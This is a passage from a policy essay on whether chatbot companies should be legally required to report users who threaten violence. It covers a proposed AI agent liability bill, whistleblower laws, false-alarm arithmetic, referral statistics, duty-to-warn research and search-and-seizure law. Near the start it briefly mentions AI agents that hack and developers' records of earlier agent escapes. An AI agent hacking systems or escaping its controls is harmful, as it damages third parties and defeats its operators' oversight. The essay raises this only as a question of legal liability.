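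Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to close that gap. The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. According to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would create criminal and civil liability for two groups:

- operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking;
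- developers who fail to put reasonable safeguards in place, and who knew or should have known that their agent could hack.

The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives might even go to prison.

The bill would not make silence an offence, but it could make concealment a worse strategy, because a developer with internal records of earlier escapes would struggle to deny knowing that its agents could hack. The "should have known" standard also removes some of the benefit of not investigating, though it is a low standard of fault for a crime punishable by prison. The bill would do nothing about a company that fails to report a dangerous user.

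According to 葉, Ohm also told the hearing that the law does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks their frontier models or a hostile group exploits them. This is broadly true of federal law, but California's incident-reporting statute covers some thefts of model weights.

### Employees who speak out

Regulators, investors and prosecutors need evidence of what a company knew, and employees often have it first. The public learned from the *Wall Street Journal*, not from OpenAI, that staff had debated whether to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

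In September 2024, several former insiders testified to a Senate judiciary subcommittee. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, said that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He said OpenAI had not made internal security a priority despite its public claims. Saunders asked for "a clear point of contact" and legal protection for employees who report problems (transcript in Hendrix, 2024, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also asked Congress to strengthen whistleblower protection.

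Saunders' testimony illustrates a gap in whistleblower laws, which mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. Weak security at an AI company is not necessarily illegal. Contracts can also discourage people from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company abandoned the practice after press reports.

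Lawmakers have since tried to protect more kinds of disclosure:

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they can report | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act |
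| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Lawbreaking, security gaps that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures that seriously endanger the public | Federal authorities, Congress, or people in the company with power to act |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, in some cases, the public |

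The federal bill would have covered the security gaps that Saunders described. It would let employees who suffer retaliation seek reinstatement and double back pay, and stop companies from using contracts to remove these rights. Congress does not appear to have passed it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give the person who made the report monthly updates. The American rules mostly don't protect reports to the press. The EU directive allows public disclosure if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the employee reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. But an engineer fired in San Francisco would have trouble relying on European employment protections.

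When Anthropic went public, its staff gained another protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected securities fraud, even if they report it only to a supervisor. The SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. An employee who knows that a risk disclosure is a half-truth may therefore have better protection than one who knows only that a product is dangerous.

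None of this would clearly have protected an OpenAI investigator who called the RCMP herself after managers rejected her advice. SB 53 was not yet in force in June 2025, and a potential shooting by one person would fall well short of its definition of a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected violation of the law, and courts have applied it to crimes by people other than the employer. But a shooting that has not happened is not yet a violation, and it is unclear whether the law covers a call to foreign police. Passing on the user's messages might also have broken her confidentiality agreement and American privacy law. Canada's Criminal Code forbids employers from punishing staff for giving police information about an offence, but only if the employer or someone acting for it committed the offence.

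## What does it cost to make companies report?

Any reporting duty broad enough to cover the Tumbler Ridge shooter would also make companies give police the names of people who were never going to hurt anyone. Very few users are planning an attack, so even accurate software will flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones.

### False alarms

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, and 1,000 of them will go on to attack someone. Its software flags 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These figures are hypothetical, and no real system is likely to predict violence so well. The software would flag 990 attackers and miss 10, but it would also flag about a million other people, so a flagged user would have roughly a one in 1,000 chance of being an attacker.

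Now suppose employees read every flagged conversation, and that they recognise 90% of the attackers and clear 99% of the harmless users:

| Hypothetical figures | Attackers | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged by software | 990 | About 1,000,000 |
| Still suspected after human review | 891 | About 10,000 |

After review, about one suspect in 12 is a real attacker. That is a large improvement, but the reviewers have also cleared 99 people who will attack someone. At ten minutes per flag, the review would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for around 100 people, which a company with a billion users can afford. The heavier burden falls on the 10,000 harmless people the company would report and on the police who would have to investigate them.

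If only 100 users were attackers, the reviewers would report about 89 of them, along with the same 10,000 harmless people. Dividing users into attackers and harmless people is too crude, though, because some people who would never have killed anyone are still frightening somebody, and the police should hear about them.

For example, OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he described to ChatGPT how he would rape and kill his former girlfriend. Police found he had also been harassing her with calls and messages. In August 2026 he pleaded guilty to three felony charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). Nobody can know whether he would have killed her, but the referral was justified.

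### Flags, bans and referrals in practice

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many conversations it had reviewed, which countries received the referrals, or how many led to charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

At that rate OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year, less than a tenth of the number in the hypothetical. Its reviewers may be much better at clearing harmless people than those in the hypothetical, or the company may still be leaving out many users whom a broad legal duty would cover. Knowing the number of flags and the outcomes of the referrals would help determine which is true.

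Anthropic publishes more about its bans, though it does not separate violence from other violations. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals in the second half of 2024. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals in the first half of 2026. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 4% to nearly 11%, but this does not show how often bans are mistaken, because most banned users never appeal and the company may have become more generous to those who do. Anthropic was able to reverse these bans, whereas someone whom a company reports to the police has no comparable way to undo the report.

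A mistaken or incomplete referral can do serious harm before anyone corrects it. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer who, according to the authorities, spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

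He denies guilt, and the referral may have been right. His lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The police file in the Florida stalking case also lacked the replies. The replies can show that a conversation was fiction, or that the chatbot introduced the violent idea, so leaving them out could hurt the suspect and spare the company some embarrassment.

### Child abuse reports and school alerts

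The duty to report child sexual abuse material gives the best evidence of what happens when the law requires online companies to report at scale. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 20.5 million reports from all sources in 2024. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports by the company in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's figure overstates the number of cases, because the company may report the same user or image more than once and counts follow-up reports separately.

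A 2024 Stanford Internet Observatory study, based on interviews with police and others who handle the reports, found that officers struggled to tell which ones were urgent. Many reports lacked basic information, and a report that would lead police to an abused child could look much like one about a tasteless joke. Figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties show that police in Ireland received 4,192 reports from the American centre in 2020. Police confirmed 852 of them, about a fifth, as child abuse material and identified 471 as false alarms.

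Threats of violence would probably be harder to sort than child safety reports. Of Anthropic's 15,079 child safety reports in early 2026, 12,614 came from software that compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Police have no comparable database for identifying people who are about to commit murder.

In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photos, and the company reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still would not restore his account, *The New York Times* reported the following year. The photos were of the kind the software is designed to flag, but he was innocent because he had taken them for medical reasons. The same problem arises when a novelist asks a chatbot how a character would plan a shooting.

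American schools have used software to scan students' writing for threats. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the software in one Kansas district had raised about 1,200 alerts in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be of no concern. In Tennessee, where a 2023 law requires schools to report threats of mass violence immediately, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke to classmates, and she spent the night in jail. A rule that leaves no time to ask what a teenager meant will produce more cases like hers.

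### Did duty-to-warn laws increase homicides?

After California's *Tarasoff* ruling that therapists must protect people their patients threaten, most American states adopted some version of that duty. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) found that laws requiring therapists to warn raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or about 5%.

Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, compared how homicide changed between 1981 and 2003 in states that adopted a duty for therapists to warn and in states that did not, controlling for unemployment, policing, alcohol taxes and many other factors. Laws that required a warning were associated with more homicides. He found no significant effect for laws that merely allowed therapists to warn. The effect was larger by around seven percentage points when he excluded killings by strangers, which makes sense because the duty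 usually applies to victims the therapist can identify. The laws were not generally associated with car theft, larceny or robbery, so the link with homicide probably doesn't just reflect a general rise in crime.

His explanation is that patients stopped confiding in therapists, and that therapists avoided dangerous patients or preferred not to ask about violence. He cites a 1978 survey in which a quarter of therapists said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. But he concedes that therapists had a reason to exaggerate the harm done by a law that exposed them to lawsuits.

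There are good reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. Edwards had no data on what patients said or whether they left treatment. He cites British research attributing about 10% of homicides to people recently in contact with mental health services. If the American share was similar, those homicides would have had to rise by half to increase the total by 5%. Edwards answers that the laws may also have kept other people from seeking treatment, which would make the affected group larger.

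The timing also complicates his estimate. Most of the states that adopted a mandatory duty during his study did so between 1985 and 1991, while crack cocaine was spreading through American cities at different speeds. His data on federal cocaine arrests began only in 1993, so for earlier years he had to rely on drug-related deaths. California did not contribute to the estimate because it had adopted the duty before his data began. Econometricians have since shown that his type of comparison can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over time. No independent replication seems to have settled the matter.

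Even if the 5% figure is right, it would not carry over directly to chatbots. Patients who hide violent thoughts from a therapist may lose treatment that works, while users who hide them from ChatGPT may lose very little. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, who accuse the chatbot of feeding such thoughts, would say those users are better off. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a reporting duty would save lives on balance, and it gives some support to the view that permitting reports is safer than requiring them.

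### Privacy and people who stop asking for help

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend. The woman whom Florida police arrested after she allegedly threatened a sheriff's office had been using Claude like a diary, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). Her case is easy if the police account of the threat is right. Harder cases involve people who write about violence because they are trying not to commit it, or because somebody has hurt them.

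OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions", according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. It estimated that about 0.15% of users show explicit signs of planning suicide (Particle.news' *OpenAI Says 1.2 Million Weekly Chats Involve Suicidality*), which would be 1.5 million people in a service with a billion users. A duty to report only threats against others would still cover some suicidal users, such as a teenager who writes that she wants to die and take her stepfather with her. She may be less likely to write this if she expects it to be reported to the police.

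Some of the public anger at OpenAI's referrals to police is about what happens when officers arrive. Al-Sibai, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, reports objections that armed police often make a mental health crisis worse. Critics also fear "swatting", which means faking an emergency to send armed officers to someone's home. A malicious user could do this by opening an account in an enemy's name and typing threats. A reviewer who reads only the conversation might not notice, so the company should also state in any referral how confident it is of the user's identity.

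A credible threat to kill still needs a response, but these concerns are a reason to send some reports to a mental health crisis team, with the police in support, particularly when the user is young and has no access to weapons.

### When does a company become an agent of the state?

Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution both protect people from unreasonable search or seizure by the state. A private company that scans its own service does not need a warrant unless it is acting as the state's agent.

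In *R. v. Buhay* (2003), security guards at a Winnipeg bus station smelled marijuana, had a locker opened, found the drug in a bag and called the police. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the guards were not agents of the state, because they would have searched in the same way without the state's involvement. But the police then took the marijuana without a warrant, which violated section 8 of the Charter, and the court excluded it from evidence.

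Under that test, OpenAI was not an agent of the state in June 2025, because it scanned for its own reasons. If a statute required the scanning, the search would happen because of the state, and the government would have to show that it was reasonable. That would be difficult, because a scan of everyone's conversations begins without grounds to suspect anyone, and the Supreme Court held in *Hunter v. Southam* (1984) that the state normally needs prior authorisation, based on reasonable grounds, before it searches.

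Courts give police more latitude in emergencies. In *R. v. Tse* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a provision that let police intercept communications without a warrant to prevent serious and imminent harm. It accepted the power in principle but struck the provision down because nobody had to tell the targets afterwards. A Canadian law on referrals would be easier to defend if it required notice to the user once the danger had passed and any investigation was over. Notice would also let an innocent person correct the record.

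American courts have generally held that an online provider that reports child abuse material is not a government agent under the Fourth Amendment, largely because federal law requires it to report what it finds but not to search. A statute could still make a company a government agent by encouraging searches without requiring them. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed railways to give workers certain drug tests but did not require them to. The US Supreme Court still applied the Fourth Amendment, because the government had made clear that it wanted the tests done and wanted access to the results.

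It also matters whether an employee has read the material. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a man's email attachments to known illegal images, but no employee had opened those files. A federal appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to open them. Another appeals court had reached the opposite result in a similar case the year before. In courts that follow *Wilson*, a referral from a trained person who has read the messages is less open to legal challenge than one that software sends automatically.

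A duty to report threats that employees have already read would probably survive a court challenge in the United States, and a narrow one would be defensible in Canada. A duty to scan everyone's messages could be struck down in either country. If a court did so, police might already have prevented an attack, but prosecutors could lose the messages as evidence against the person who planned it.

Geist points out that the Department of Justice defended Canada's earlier online harms bill under the Charter on the grounds that it left out private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content. Bill C-34 covers private conversations with chatbots, and companies would find it hard to follow its crisis rule without checking what each user writes. For now, that check leads only to the chatbot ending the conversation. If Parliament added a duty to refer the same users to the police,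 a court could reasonably see the two rules together as a search on the state's behalf. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, also warn that compulsory reporting would expose private conversations on a scale that "sits uneasily with Charter protections".

### Not looking, or reporting everything

A company that is liable only for what it knows can protect itself by knowing less. The child abuse figures suggest how much a company's choices affect what it finds. Apple, which had abandoned a plan to check users' photos for known abuse images, made 267 reports to the American centre in 2023, while Google made about 1.5 million. Both companies complied with the same statute. The gap does not prove that Apple was avoiding a legal burden, because Apple had serious privacy reasons for its decision and the two companies' services differ.

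Penalties for failing to report create the opposite problem. In the earlier hypothetical, suppose a company pays a $10 million fine for each flagged attacker it fails to report and spends $100 preparing each report. Reporting all million flagged users would cost about $100 million. Reviewing them first would save most of that money but expose the company to $990 million in fines for the 99 attackers its reviewers wrongly cleared. The cheapest course is to skip the review and report everyone. The company bears none of the harm to the people it reports and little of the burden on the police.

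Banks seem to have reacted in much this way to the duty to report suspected money laundering. American institutions filed around 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The economist Előd Takáts argues that if fines for missing a criminal are too high, banks report so many customers that investigators can no longer tell from the reports whom to look at, a problem he calls "crying wolf". He concluded that lower fines could produce better information. A legislature that doubled the penalty after each missed attack might therefore make the next attacker harder to find.

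A single law can encourage companies both to detect less and to report too much. Suppose the law treats a company as knowing about an account once its software flags it, and penalises the company for not reporting it. The company would then do best to make the software less sensitive and report every account it still flags. The police would receive many reports that nobody had read, and none about the users the software had stopped flagging.

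### Monitoring duties and liability for what a company should have known

A duty to monitor removes the advantage of not looking, but it is the remedy most likely to make the company an agent of the state. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires reporting in Article 18 but, in Article 8, bans any general obligation to monitor what users store or send. This protects privacy but leaves companies with an incentive not to look.

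Holding a company liable for what it should have known is more flexible, since a court can consider what was practical. But juries judge with hindsight. After a shooting, they see one conversation and not the many others that the software would have had trouble distinguishing from it. Companies would respond to the risk of such verdicts by monitoring all users more closely and reporting more of them. A court should therefore ask whether the company ran its chosen system competently, and hesitate to rule that it should have built a more intrusive one.

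A regulator could also require companies to publish how their software performs on a standard set of invented conversations, some dangerous and some merely dark. The results would embarrass a company that had set its software to detect nothing. This requirement carries less constitutional risk than a minimum sensitivity set by law, because it does not require a particular level of surveillance. But it is less certain to work, because a company that did not mind the embarrassment could leave its settings unchanged.

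### Safe harbours and independent triage

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Existing ones mostly protect disclosure. American banks are immune from suit when they report a customer's suspicious transactions, and online providers have broad protection when they report child abuse material. Such rules stop fear of lawsuits from discouraging justified reports, but they also make over-reporting worse, because a company then faces legal risk only if it fails to report.

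A better safe harbour would protect a company that decides carefully, whether or not it refers the user. A company would qualify if a trained person read the conversation in context, applied a published standard, and recorded the reasons at the time. If that person decided in good faith not to refer the user, the company would not be liable merely because the decision turned out to be wrong. In the hypothetical, this would remove the company's $990 million financial incentive to skip the review.

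Victims' lawyers would object that good faith is easy to claim and hard to disprove. The protection should therefore depend on the written record, and a company should lose it if somebody overrules the reviewer for reasons unrelated to the danger. If the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are right that executives rejected the investigators' advice in order to protect OpenAI's image, OpenAI would have had no safe harbour. If the investigators themselves had considered the account and reasonably decided against a referral, OpenAI would have had one, and the families would have no claim for the failure to warn, which they would find very hard to accept. But reviewers need this protection to have a real choice. If their employer had to pay damages every time they wrongly decided against a referral, they would learn to make unwarranted referrals.

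The safe harbour should not protect reckless reports. If a company ignores obvious signs that what it is reporting is fiction, and someone loses a job or spends weeks in custody as a result, that person should be able to sue.

Under independent triage, a specialist body would review companies' reports before they reached the police. It could employ clinicians as well as former officers, discard weak reports, and decide whether a user needs a police visit, a call from a crisis worker or nothing. It could also combine the reports with information that companies don't have. In June 2025, OpenAI may not have known about the fire or the guns that had brought the RCMP to Jesse Van Rootselaar's home. A body that knew about both those visits and her messages would have been better placed to judge the danger than either the company or the police.

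Such a body would hold many innocent people's private conversations, so it would need strict limits on how long it kept them and with whom it shared them. Moving it outside government might not avoid the constitutional rules. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court treated the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, formally a private nonprofit, as a governmental entity because of the powers and duties Congress had given it. Triage also cannot make up for a badly drafted reporting duty. If companies sent the body a million unread flags, it would face the same backlog as the police officers in the Stanford study.

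### Companies already monitor their users

Monitoring already happens, which gives supporters of regulation a good answer to part of the privacy objection. OpenAI was scanning conversations and reviewing flagged accounts well before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, without any statute requiring it. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), its reviewers also look at patterns in a user's behaviour over time. Users therefore already lose much of the privacy they would lose under a reporting regime, but they have no legal limits on who may read their messages for this purpose and no public standard for deciding whom to report.

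Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR, in a report carried by OPB, that nobody examines the companies' safety systems except "the same people who make money from it". Owen and Hayes make a similar point about OpenAI's defence of its silence. The company had said that reporting too readily could harm young people, for example if police arrived unannounced at their door. They consider that concern "not entirely unreasonable" but say the decision cannot be left to a company alone.

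This answer works well against the claim that any statute would bring surveillance to a private space. A statute could reduce surveillance by barring companies from keeping flagged conversations indefinitely or using them for anything but safety. The answer works less well as a defence of compulsory scanning. A user who dislikes being watched can now choose a company that monitors less or run a model on her own computer. A duty to scan would remove the first option and push some of the most dangerous users towards running their own models.

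Disclosure rules have fewer drawbacks, and Geist would start with them. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. A law could require each company to publish how many conversations its software flagged, how many a person read, how many it referred to the police, and what the police found in cases where they told the company. Those numbers would not identify anyone, and legislators could use them instead of the invented ones here to decide how low to set a referral threshold.
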